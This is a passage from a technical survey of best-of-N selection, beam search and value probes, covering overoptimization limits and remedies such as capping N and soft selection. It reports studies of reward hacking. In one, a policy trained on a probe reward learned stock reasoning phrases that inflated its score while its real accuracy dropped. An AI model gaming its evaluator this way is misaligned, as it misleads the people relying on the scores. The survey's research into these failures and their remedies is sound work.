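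The probe therefore missed a growing share of the available correct answers. It trailed a perfect selector by 2.4 points with two candidates and by 10.1 points with 32. Laplace-distributed errors would produce a plateau like this, but it could also arise if the model repeats the same wrong answer on some questions and the probe accepts it. Telling these explanations apart would require the quantile curve for each type of question.

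Picking the most common answer still worked about as well as picking with the probe. At N = 32, the probe was ahead by 0.7 points on TriviaQA. On three other sets of factual questions, it was ahead by 0.9 points on EntityQ and behind by 3.4 on NQ-open and 0.3 on SimpleQA.

### When simple features choose as well

A probe can also beat random choice even when its scores contain little information about correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin, tests this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. The model wrote four answers to each logic puzzle, and a linear probe read the hidden states of the finished answers.

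Among the test questions, 39 had both correct and incorrect candidate answers. The probe chose a correct one for 34 of them, compared with the 23 expected from a random choice. But a selector that used only simple features, such as an answer's length and whether it had a line stating the final answer, chose correctly for 35.

This happened because some answers had no readable conclusion, usually because the model had run out of space. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one answer had this problem, and in 26 groups, avoiding such answers guaranteed a correct choice.

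Kirin then collected a second pool in which every answer had a readable conclusion. On the 32 test questions with mixed results, choosing by the probe gave a correct answer 27 times, choosing by simple features did so 24 times, and choosing at random would do so about 21 times. The probe may have a real advantage, but the 95 percent interval for its lead over simple features runs from −6 to +25 percentage points.

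Something similar may contribute to the results of Guo and colleagues. Their scorer gave especially high or low weight to numbers, to words such as "answer" and "boxed", and to the token that marks the end of an answer. A scorer could detect at these tokens whether the model reached a properly formatted conclusion. They compared their scorer with large reward models, so their results don't show how much of the gain a selector based on length and format would have achieved.

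Kirin also used a probe to save computation by dropping weak answers early. The model started six answers to each of 180 harder puzzles. After 80 tokens, the probe kept the two it rated highest, and it later chose between them. The chosen answer was correct for 45.6 percent of the puzzles, compared with 42.2 percent when the probe chose among four complete answers, a difference that could be due to chance. For 83.3 percent of the puzzles, at least one of six complete answers was correct, so the probe often failed to pick a correct candidate when there was one.

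### The policy's own confidence

Some scores from inside a policy don't require training a probe. For example, a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the average logarithm of those probabilities can serve as a measure of its confidence. This measure doesn't require labelled outcomes, but it also has no direct connection with success.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, tested it on 120 competition mathematics problems. They sampled 80 answers to each from several models and compared ways of choosing among them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the model with the highest accuracy on single answers, the results were:

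| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 75.56% |
| Highest average log probability, N = 80 | 65.83% |
| Highest total log probability, N = 80 | 77.50% |
| Most common answer, N = 80 | 78.33% |
| At least one correct answer among the 80 | 91.67% |

As the pool of candidates grew, choosing the answer with the highest average log probability lowered accuracy by almost 10 points, even though the pool contained a correct answer for more problems. Choosing by total log probability slightly improved accuracy.

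The two scores use the same token probabilities and differ only in how they treat length. Every token adds a negative number to the total, so the total favours short answers. The average removes this penalty, but it can favour a long answer full of highly predictable tokens, such as repeated calculations. Hariri and colleagues don't establish that this caused the fall. A value probe that averages over tokens could have a similar problem if its errors depend on length.

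The test had only 120 problems, so the drop amounts to about 12 of them. The result shows that selecting answers by an internal signal can work badly even with a strong model and an N easily small enough to use in practice, but it is little evidence about probes fitted to outcomes.

### The same probe as a selector and as a reward

Selection and training put very different amounts of pressure on a probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried both with one probe in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project report. Their policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, which they had trained by reinforcement learning to solve Countdown puzzles. To solve one, the model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each of three or four given numbers once and equals a target. A program can check every answer exactly.

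The probe read the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.98 overall and averaged 0.93 among answers to the same problem. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy on 406 problems from 54.9 to 67.0 percent, a gain of 12.1 points. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain was 8.6 points.

Much of the sampling was unnecessary. When Yeung and Ramaswamy instead drew answers one at a time and stopped at the first with a predicted chance of success above 95 percent, they reached 67.5 percent accuracy with an average of 6.3 answers.

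They then trained the policy for 100 steps with the probe score as its only reward. They also recorded the exact checker's scores, which did not affect training. The checker gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a well-formed wrong one and 0 otherwise.

| Training step | Average probe score | Average mark from the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
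| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The first run is a clear example of overoptimization. The true result barely changed during the first 20 steps and then fell by about 25 points, while the probe's score approached its maximum. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the policy, the true result began to fall almost immediately and dropped from 0.30 to 0.17.

In the second run, the policy learned a style with many stock features of careful reasoning, such as numbered steps and the phrases "step by step" and "this works". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted these features in each answer. Among the original policy's answers, which they had used to fit the probe, 15 percent had at least three, and the number of features had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After the second run, every answer had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03.

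The same shortcut did little harm in selection, where the original policy wrote the 16 candidates and the style was evidence of correctness. Selecting from more candidates can still turn up rare answers that have the style but are wrong, though only about one in eight of the original policy's wrong answers had three or more of these features. The report gives no accuracy for more than 16 candidates.

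Training could also have affected the probe more directly, by changing the hidden states it reads. The report's evidence is that after training, but not before, pushing hidden states along the probe's direction raised accuracy by 8 points more than a random push did. This difference appeared at one of three push strengths, with about 100 examples, and is about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be noise.

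The damage occurred only when the probe was the sole reward. When the researchers multiplied the probe score by the checker's mark, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, and accuracy stayed at the level reached with ordinary training.

### What up to 64 candidates can reveal

These experiments give reasonable evidence that a probe can improve a policy's choices on the tasks it was trained on, with N up to 16 and in some cases 64. Harm doesn't always require a large N, since Eurus-7B did worse than random when choosing among four candidates. If a scorer's ranking is wrong across the board, the problem is noticeable even at small N.

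When a scorer is wrong only in the top fraction δ, Gui and colleagues' limit on the effect of that defect is 1 − (1 − δ)^N. The table applies this limit to the largest N in each type of experiment.

| Experiment | Largest N | Limit for a defect in the top 1% | Limit for a defect in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot scorer without a simulator | 2 | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Looped model, logic puzzles | 4 | 4 points | 0.4 points |
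| Countdown puzzles | 16 | 15 points | 1.6 points |
| Factual questions | 32 | 28 points | 3.2 points |
| Mathematics, code and common sense | 64 | 47 points | 6.2 points |

Only the last two could have exposed a serious defect in the top 1 percent. In the earlier example with one overrated failure in a hundred, success falls from 85 percent at N = 16 to 53 percent at N = 64. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 1 point over the same range, so their scorer can't have had a defect of that size on most questions. It could have had one on a minority of questions if improvements on the others offset the loss.

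A defect in the top 0.1 percent of candidates could have gone unnoticed in every experiment. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 75 percent, the standard error is about 2 points, so a loss of up to 6 points could be hard to see, especially while other questions were still improving. The possible loss is about ten times larger with a thousand candidates, so results at N = 64 don't show that much wider searches are safe.

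For robots, the probe scores many more than N candidates per episode. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an episode of 300 steps with a new choice every five steps involves 60 decisions, or 960 candidates at N = 16. If the candidates were independent, 62 percent of such episodes would include at least one snippet from the policy's top 0.1 percent. One bad snippet may matter little, because the arm can often recover, but a probe that repeatedly gives the same mistake a high score could keep the arm from finishing the task.

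Researchers could run a wider test on existing answers, without new sampling. Hariri and colleagues have released their 80 answers to each of the mathematics problems, along with the outcomes. Running an open model over its own stored answers would recreate the hidden states, so a researcher could fit a probe on some problems and measure its accuracy on the others for every N up to 80. Testing beyond N = 80 would require several thousand answers per problem, which no value-probe experiment described here has used.

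## Search that consults the probe at every step

Best-of-N with complete answers uses the probe once, after the policy has finished writing. A search uses it many times along the way, to decide which unfinished answers to continue. The simplest such method for language models is *step-level beam search*, where a step is usually a line or paragraph of reasoning:

1. Expand: the policy writes several continuations of each unfinished answer, or path.
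2. Score: the probe or another scorer rates every extended path.
3. Keep: the search retains the b highest-scoring paths and deletes the rest.
4. Repeat until the remaining paths are complete.

The number b is the width of the search. With b = 1, the search is greedy and follows a single path. If every path gets only one continuation, the search deletes nothing until the end, and the method reduces to best-of-N.

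Searching step by step can greatly reduce the sampling needed. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the policy gets each one right half the time and can't recover from a mistake. A single attempt succeeds 3 percent of the time. If a perfect scorer picks the best of four attempts, the success rate rises to 12 percent. If the scorer instead picks among four continuations at every step, the policy writes the same amount of text and succeeds (1 − 0.5⁴)⁵ = 72 percent of the time. The advantage depends on judging unfinished work correctly, which is often harder than judging a complete answer.

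### Deleting the right path

The search can't recover a path after deleting it. If each step has a 2 percent chance of deleting every remaining path that could reach the right answer, the chance of keeping at least one such path through 30 steps is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, worked out where such a risk comes from. They assume that a score equals true value plus a limited bias and independent normal noise. A greedy search then goes wrong whenever at least one dead-end path outscores all the good ones. With G good paths and D dead ends, the probability of this is at least

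Φ(a)^G · [1 − Φ(a + γ)^D]

for any number a. Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a, and γ is the largest lead that any good path has over any dead end before noise, measured in units of the noise. The first factor is the probability that no good path gets an error above a. The second is the probability that at least one dead end gets an error above a + γ, enough to overcome the lead.

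For example, suppose one good path has a lead of exactly one unit of noise. The search deletes it 24 percent of the time against one dead end, 45 percent against three, and 74 percent against 15. (The bound guarantees only 49 percent in the last case.) A scorer therefore makes more mistakes with a weak policy, which produces few good steps and many bad ones.

As in best-of-N, sampling more continuations makes the choice worse only if the scorer's errors make the quantile curve fall.

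A wider search is safer, because at least b dead ends must then outscore every good path. The protection is weaker than it looks if the dead ends are near-copies that the scorer overrates together. Joo and Klabjan therefore keep the set of paths with the highest value of

sum of scores − B · √(sum of similarities)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of kept paths, including each path paired with itself, and similarity ranges from 0 to 1. With B = 1, two near-copies that score 0.9 each get 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. Two unrelated paths that score 0.9 and 0.5 get 1.4 − 1.41 = −0.01, so the search prefers them. This rule improved on ordinary search by 17 to 35 percent on average, and it beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

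Another remedy is to let the search backtrack. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Moitra, Risteski and Foster (2025) treat the search as a random walk on the tree of partial answers, which sometimes removes the latest step instead of adding one. They prove that backtracking makes the search more robust to small errors in the scorer, which would otherwise grow as the answer gets longer.

### Moving into unfamiliar states

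Each choice also determines what the probe evaluates next, which may be unlike the ordinary attempts it was fitted to. After ten selections, a path consists of ten steps that the probe rated highly, a combination the policy might almost never produce by itself. If the probe overrates a certain style of reasoning, the search adds more of that style at each step and moves the hidden states further from the probe's training data. Choosing once among complete answers avoids this feedback because the policy wrote all of them without the probe.

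The same can happen to a robot whose selector chooses again after every few movements, and a robot can't undo what it has done. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) bounds how far one such choice falls short of the best available action. One term in the bound comes from trying too few actions. It shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidate actions and d is the number of dimensions searched, so halving it in three dimensions takes eight times as many candidates. The errors of the world model and of the ranking are separate terms that don't depend on N, so more candidates eventually barely improve the bound.

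### How far repeated selection can push

The KL divergence from the policy puts one choice and many choices on the same scale. Best-of-N can make any particular action at most N times as likely as before, since each of the N draws produces it with only the policy's own probability. The divergence is the average logarithm of such ratios. One choice among 16 candidates therefore moves the distribution by at most ln 16 = 2.77 nats. Over successive steps the divergences add up, so a greedy search of 30 steps can reach

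30 × ln 16 = 83 nats

The scorer rates 480 candidates during this search. If it instead chose once from 480 complete answers, the limit would be ln 480 = 6.2 nats, even though the policy would have to write 30 times as much text.

These figures are upper limits. The formula that Gao and colleagues used for a single choice gives 1.84 nats for 16 candidates, or 55 nats over 30 steps, and a step at which all the continuations are identical adds nothing. A large divergence also doesn't imply harm. Suppose the unaided policy gets each of the 30 steps right half the time, so it succeeds about once in a billion attempts. A search that always finds the right step moves the distribution by 30 × ln 2 = 21 nats and almost always succeeds, while 480 complete answers sampled from the unaided policy would almost certainly all be wrong.

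The search can reach rare bad answers just as easily. If the policy writes an answer that the probe badly overrates once in a billion attempts, the chance of finding it among 480 complete answers is about one in two million. A step-by-step search can construct that answer nearly every time if the probe favours each of its steps. Even testing the probe on thousands of complete answers would probably never reveal that defect.

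### Search compared with repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the effect of widening a search. Their policies were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, which they trained on GSM8K's school problems and MATH's competition problems. They used two kinds of scorer. An outcome value model estimates the probability that a partial solution will end in the correct answer, as a value probe does. A process reward model predicts whether the steps are correct. The researchers fine-tuned both scorers from the policies as full 7-billion-parameter networks, far larger and more flexible than a probe.

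The search kept from 1 to 32 paths and generated eight continuations of each at every step, for up to 30 steps on MATH. Yu and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling, which generated the same number of complete solutions without a scorer. The search had an advantage because it generated roughly eight times as many steps.

The outcome measure was *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The table shows the search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, on MATH with DeepSeekMath. In the two "unfamiliar" rows, the policy and the scorers trained only on problems from the other difficulty levels.

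| Problems | Outcome scorer, 1 path | Outcome scorer, 32 paths | Process scorer, 1 path | Process scorer, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
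| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The search beat repeated sampling in every comparison when each used one path, but lost in every comparison at 32 paths. On the full MATH benchmark, at only four paths, repeated sampling had already overtaken the search that used the outcome scorer. On GSM8K, the search that used the process scorer led by more than 20 points with one path, but was behind at 16 paths and trailed by about 5 points at 32. The deficit was generally larger on harder and unfamiliar problems, where a search would be most useful.

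A search can fail because the policy never writes a good continuation, or because the scorer deletes all the good ones. To separate the two causes, Yu and colleagues had the policy complete each partial solution 16 times on MATH and four times on GSM8K, and they counted the partial solution as good if any completion was correct. In searches where the outcome scorer kept 8 of 64 candidates, deletion caused 77 to 89 percent of the failures, depending on the policy and the problems. These figures may be somewhat too high, since one lucky completion makes a poor path count as good.

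The researchers also looked at the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one good candidate, but the share of problems for which the scorer kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. When the search deleted the last good path, good paths were usually rare, as Joo and Klabjan's analysis would predict.

Yu and colleagues kept a good path more often when they drew the surviving paths at random, favoring those with higher scores, than when they always kept the highest-scoring ones. The gain was up to 2.0 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.8 on unfamiliar problems. They measured this at individual selections, so it isn't certain how much whole searches would improve.

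### Coverage and the answer a user gets

High coverage is useful only if something can pick out the correct solution. An exact checker can do this for formal proofs, but otherwise the same imperfect scorer may have to choose among the 32 answers. Repeated sampling also has an advantage in coverage because its solutions are independent, while the survivors of a search may share most of their steps. A search with lower coverage could still produce the better single answer.

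When a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, a search can solve more tasks without becoming more useful. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked the accepted program with more thorough tests. More attempts solved more tasks but also let through more faulty programs. When faulty programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free sampling.

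*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compares methods by the accuracy of their final answers, which is closer to what a user experiences. Tree search did no better than best-of-N with a process reward model (PRM), although it generated considerably more text. The PRM became less reliable as the reasoning got longer. The tree search method with the best average rank used the PRM only on finished solutions.

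The result may differ with another kind of guide. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that beam search has an advantage over best-of-N in a setting where the policy's own token probabilities, estimated from samples, guide the search and an external reward model rates only complete answers.

### Searches guided by hidden states

Several recent systems have used probes in this way. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters to judge reasoning steps from the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. For the training data, another language model labelled the steps in about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The beam search kept five paths and generated five continuations of each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

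| Task | One answer | Best-of-N with the probe | Beam search with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.4 | 92.7 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 95.6 | 96.1 | 98.8 |
| ProofNet, university proofs | 74.1 | 74.1 | 95.6 |
| Trip planning | 8.1 | 15.0 | 13.4 |
| Calendar planning | 23.5 | 26.0 | 48.0 |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | 86.8 | 88.6 | 96.7 |
| ScienceQA, science | 92.7 | 96.9 | 96.7 |

N was 5 for the planning tasks and 10 for the others, so the search also did more sampling. The search did much better than best-of-N on proofs, calendar planning and StrategyQA, but on MATH it was 5.6 points worse than a single answer without selection. Two 7-billion-parameter process reward models also did worse than a single answer there, at 88.1 and 89.8 percent, so the drop may be due more to the search procedure than to the probe. The experiment used only one search width, so it can't show whether a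 wider search would have reversed the gains.

*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger but gentler search. Its system, Gambit, runs 256 attempts at a problem in parallel. A two-layer network scores each paragraph from the final layer's hidden state at the paragraph's end, and an attempt's score is the average over its paragraphs. Every 200 tokens, Gambit deletes the 16 lowest-scoring attempts and starts new branches from the 16 highest. An attempt can branch only after it has produced 12,000 tokens of its own, because early scores are too noisy. Gambit chooses the final answer by a vote among all finished attempts, weighted by score.

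The fairest comparison is with a system that uses the same scorer to delete weak attempts but never replaces them. Across three policies and five sets of problems, Gambit was more accurate than that system in 12 of 15 cases and equally accurate in the other three. Its largest gain was 3.3 percentage points, or one problem in a contest of 30. Gambit also generated up to 68.5 percent fewer tokens than 256 independent attempts, because its branches share the text they start from.

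On one hard contest problem, Yang and colleagues paused 64 attempts midway and continued only from the highest-scoring one. Of the 64 continuations, 87.5 percent reached the right answer, compared with 6.2 percent of independent attempts. They warn against always doing this, since a confident but wrong start would ruin every continuation. On another problem, Gambit repeatedly branched from a high-scoring attempt that ended with 203 instead of 204. In one branch, the model tested the formula on a simpler case, found the mistake and gave the right answer.

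Gambit may survive so many selections partly because each one changes the pool so little. Replacing the bottom sixteenth of the attempts with copies of the top sixteenth shifts the pool by only about (2/16) × ln 2 = 0.09 nats, while keeping one continuation in eight can shift it by up to 2.1 nats. When memory shortages made the system refill the pool from one or two leading attempts, the search collapsed onto them and the answers got worse. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) describes another way to weaken the selection, which is to score each possible next move from the hidden state it would produce, then draw one at random with probabilities that favour high scores.

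### Values backed up through a maximum

Beam search uses scores only to keep or delete paths. Some planning and learning methods also pass values backwards, giving each state the value of the action with the highest estimated value. A value inflated by the winner's curse can then change decisions made earlier in the tree, as well as making the forecast too high.

For example, a planner might choose between stopping, which is certain to be worth 0.5, and continuing to a state with four actions that are each worth 0.4. The estimate for each action is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability. The highest of the four estimates is 0.6 unless all four are too low, which happens one time in 16. The planner passes this highest estimate back as the state's value. It averages 0.575, and the planner wrongly continues 94 percent of the time. With only one action in the second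 state, it would wrongly continue half the time. This maximization bias makes a state with many options, or with noisy estimates, look better than it is.

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed using two independent sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to value it. In the example, the second estimate of the chosen action is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2, so it averages the correct 0.4. The planner still makes the wrong choice half the time, because removing the bias doesn't remove the noise.

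When the actions differ in value, double estimation underestimates the best one on average. If one of the four actions is worth 0.5 and the other three are worth 0.4, the first set of estimates picks the best action in 9 of 16 cases, and the average value passed back is 0.456. This is below 0.5 but matches the average true value of the action picked.

Van Hasselt demonstrated the bias with a simulated roulette player who could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average, so the best decision is to leave. Q-learning is a standard method that updates each action's value using the highest estimate in the next state. After 100,000 rounds of updates, it valued every bet at more than $22. Each bet led back to the same table, so the inflated maximum fed into the next round of estimates. Double estimation came close to the true values much sooner.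 Overestimation remains pervasive in reinforcement learning, according to *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025).

A probe fitted once to recorded outcomes doesn't have this problem, because its training targets aren't computed by taking a maximum. The problem can arise when a tree search gives each node the highest probe score among its children, or when engineers train the probe on the resulting values. Two probes would then help only to the extent that their errors are independent. Fitting them to separate data makes their random errors differ, but both may still learn the same shortcut from the same hidden states.

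Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, built the number of candidates into the values themselves. Their training target for an action is

r + γ · (highest Q among N actions sampled in the next state)

where r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards. With N = 1, Q is the value of following the policy unaided. As N grows, it approaches the value of the best behaviour possible using only actions the policy might take. For any N in between, Q is the value of a policy that will go on choosing the best of N at every later step. It therefore has the right target for repeated selection, unlike a probe fitted to the unaided policy's outcomes.

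Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that a larger N never gives a worse policy when the values are exact. They then learned approximate values from datasets recorded on simulated robots and tried N from 5 to 400. On some datasets, performance rose with N, as the theorem predicts. On datasets that mixed half-trained and expert behaviour, small values of N did well and performance tended to fall as N grew, even though the method used several value networks to counter overestimation. On other datasets, the results were erratic. In separate kitchen tasks, the best N was 8 for two tasks and 64 for the third.

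They attribute the decline to larger samples being more likely to include an unusual action with a badly inflated value, which then affects both the training targets and the final choice. The experiment changed N in both places at once, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from each. Very few candidates were enough to get much of the benefit. In one task, choosing the best of five random actions at every step raised the return from about 0 to 2,000.

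## Limiting selection and staying close to the policy

If a handful of candidates already brings most of the benefit, the simplest defence against overoptimization is to apply less selection. Engineers can sample fewer candidates, give the probe's scores less weight when choosing among them, or penalise choices that deviate too far from the policy. Each remedy avoids some of the harm from the probe's errors but loses some of the benefit of its accurate estimates.

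### The restraint built into best-of-N

Best-of-N can pick only actions that the policy itself proposed. As Wahi notes, an output that the policy never produces can't win, and the chance of finding a rare bad one depends on its probability and on the number of draws. KL divergence puts a number on this restraint. For a random candidate, every rank u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while the winner's rank has the density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners:

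KL = ln N + (N − 1) · (average of ln u) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

because ln u averages −1/N for the winner. The formula is exact if no two candidates tie. Otherwise it is an upper limit, a result that Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, credit to Beirami and colleagues.

| N | Highest possible KL (nats) | Largest possible change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
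| 4 | 0.64 | 47 points |
| 16 | 1.84 | 78 points |
| 64 | 3.17 | 92 points |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99 points |

The last column follows from the same density and applies to both increases and decreases. With four candidates, the worst case is a policy that succeeds 63 percent of the time and a probe that ranks every success below every failure. Best-of-4 then succeeds 16 percent of the time. With 64 candidates, very little protection is left, even though the KL divergence is only 3 nats.

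### Capping N

The most direct remedy is a limit on N. Choosing it takes the same labelled pools as estimating the quantile curve, with K candidates from each situation, all carried out. If best-of-N drew its N candidates from such a pool, the one at position j, counting up from the lowest score, would win with probability

(j − 1 choose N − 1) / (K choose N)

Weighting the outcomes by these probabilities gives an estimated success rate for every N up to K. Suppose five candidates, ordered from lowest score to highest, result in failure, failure, success, success and failure. The estimated success rate is 40 percent for N = 1, 50 percent for N = 2, 40 percent for N = 3, 20 percent for N = 4 and zero for N = 5. Estimates from a single pool this small are mostly noise, so the engineer averages them over many situations and sets N near the peak of the average.

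Gui and colleagues use a simple statistic, the *tail excess*, to decide whether a scorer needs a cap at all. With Q(u) as the quantile curve and μ as the average true value of all candidates,

tail excess = 1/(1 − τ) · ∫ from τ to 1 of (Q(u) − μ) du

The tail excess is the average true value of the candidates ranked above τ, minus the average of all candidates. If it is negative, the top-ranked candidates are worse on average than random picks. The fraction of candidates above τ has to suit the planned N. In the example with one overrated failure in a hundred, the tail excess is −0.30 for the top 1 percent but +0.62 for the top eighth, so measuring the top eighth would miss the defect.

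One test of the method used the 65 combinations of reward model and task from the public pools, with the prompts for each combination split into two halves. If the top four answers out of 32 were worse than average on one half, the N that had worked best on that half was applied to the other. Otherwise N stayed at 32. The test was then repeated with the halves swapped.

In the six combinations with a negative tail excess, all in programming, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points, because most needed no cap. Three of the six scorers, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, clearly lowered accuracy as soon as there was a second candidate to choose from, so capping selection for them amounted to ignoring the scorer.

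Gui and colleagues advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool size, because a pool gives no information about any larger N. Adding more situations doesn't help, since pools of 32 can't show what happens within the top 1/32. An engineer who wants to run best-of-256 therefore needs pools of at least 256.

**HedgeTune**, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the peak by solving an equation. It needs a sample of candidates with both a score and a true value, and it converts the scores to ranks. The success rate of best-of-N stops rising where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

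∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + N ln u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/N), which is about the top tenth when N = 10, and negative for ranks below it. The solution to the equation is therefore the N at which the gain from the top ranks no longer outweighs the loss from the lower ones. For the 1 percent example, the solution is 10.0, which matches the peak in the table of success rates.

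HedgeTune calibrates once and then uses the same setting everywhere. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger but more expensive judge could supply the true values for this calibration. For a value probe, the true values would come from carrying out the candidate actions. This is easy when answers can be checked, but with a robot it requires a simulator or many resets.

If the quantile curve changes direction more than once, the equation can have several solutions, and one of them may be a low point. If the solution is far above the number of candidates sampled per situation, it depends almost entirely on a few top scores, so the warning about extrapolation applies here too.

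### Choosing less sharply

*Soft best-of-N* draws N candidates and then picks one at random, with odds that favour high scores:

P(candidate i) = exp(λ · scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ · scoreⱼ)

When λ = 0, the rule chooses every candidate with equal probability, which is equivalent to using the policy without the probe. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Suppose the probe scores candidates A, B and C at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The scores for B and C are accurate, but A's true value could be either 0.9 or, if the probe overrated it, only 0.3.

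| Rule | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average true value if A is overrated | Average true value if A's score is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Soft, λ = 2 | 47% | 39% | 14% | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Soft, λ = 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Best-of-3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.90 |

With λ = 2, soft choice does 0.19 better than always picking the top-scoring action when A is overrated, and 0.12 worse when A is as good as it looks. The best λ depends on how often the top score is wrong, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

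Unlike best-of-N, soft choice depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. A λ that suits a probe's probabilities may therefore favor high scores far too strongly when applied to the same probe's raw output before the logistic function. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by using ranks instead of scores.

Aminian and colleagues proved a limit on how far soft best-of-N can move from the policy. For scores between 0 and 1 it is

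KL ≤ ln( N / (1 + (N − 1) · e^(−λ)) )

This value never exceeds λ, however large N becomes. With λ = 2, it is 1.66 nats for 16 candidates and 1.99 for a thousand. No action becomes more than e² = 7.4 times as likely as it was before selection, so in the 1 percent example, the overrated failures could be chosen at most 7.4 percent of the time, even with unlimited sampling. The same limit applies to good actions, so a small λ wastes much of a large pool of candidates.

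To test this, Aminian and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter language model answer prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and used another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, results got worse at large N, and soft choice reduced the damage. There was much less damage to reduce when the reward model was strong. Their theory likewise favours ordinary best-of-N when the scores contain no errors.

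Khalaf and colleagues measured the benefit of soft choice using a score with a known defect. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5 percent of answers, soft choice with a well-tuned λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

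The gains on robots look smaller. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the unsteered policy completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. Soft selection among 75 candidates raised that rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points at good settings, but most of that gain disappeared at λ = 0.5. No single setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper describes soft selection as "a modest mitigation".

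**Best-of-Poisson**, also by Khalaf and colleagues, randomises the number of candidates:

1. Draw a number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.
2. Sample n′ + 1 candidates from the policy.
3. Carry out the one with the highest score.

The method uses μ + 1 candidates on average, and since μ can take any positive value, it allows finer adjustments than a whole number N. With μ = 0.5, for instance, selection is weaker than best-of-2 but stronger than none. The resulting distribution of ranks is

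density at rank u = (μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1))

Best-of-Poisson is almost identical to the distribution that gives the highest average rank for a given KL divergence from the policy. At equal average rank, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the optimal distribution. The optimal distribution makes each action's probability proportional to π(a) · exp(λ · rank), where π(a) is the policy's own probability for action a, but sampling from it exactly is impractical for a language model.

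This efficiency applies to the score, however, and gives little protection against the score's errors. For a fixed situation, Best-of-Poisson's true value is an average of best-of-N's true values at different N, so it can't exceed the true value at the best single N. In the 1 percent example, it peaks at 86 percent, compared with 88 percent for best-of-10. It is mainly useful for fine adjustment and saving samples, and it still needs a well-chosen μ.

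### Penalising departures from the policy

Lowering N has an awkward side effect. The same number controls how hard the rule pushes on the scores and how many chances it has to find a good action, so an engineer can't reduce one without reducing the other. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, made this precise with a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of some better comparison policy. Up to a constant factor,

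shortfall ≤ R · C · ln(R/ε) / N + ε · √N

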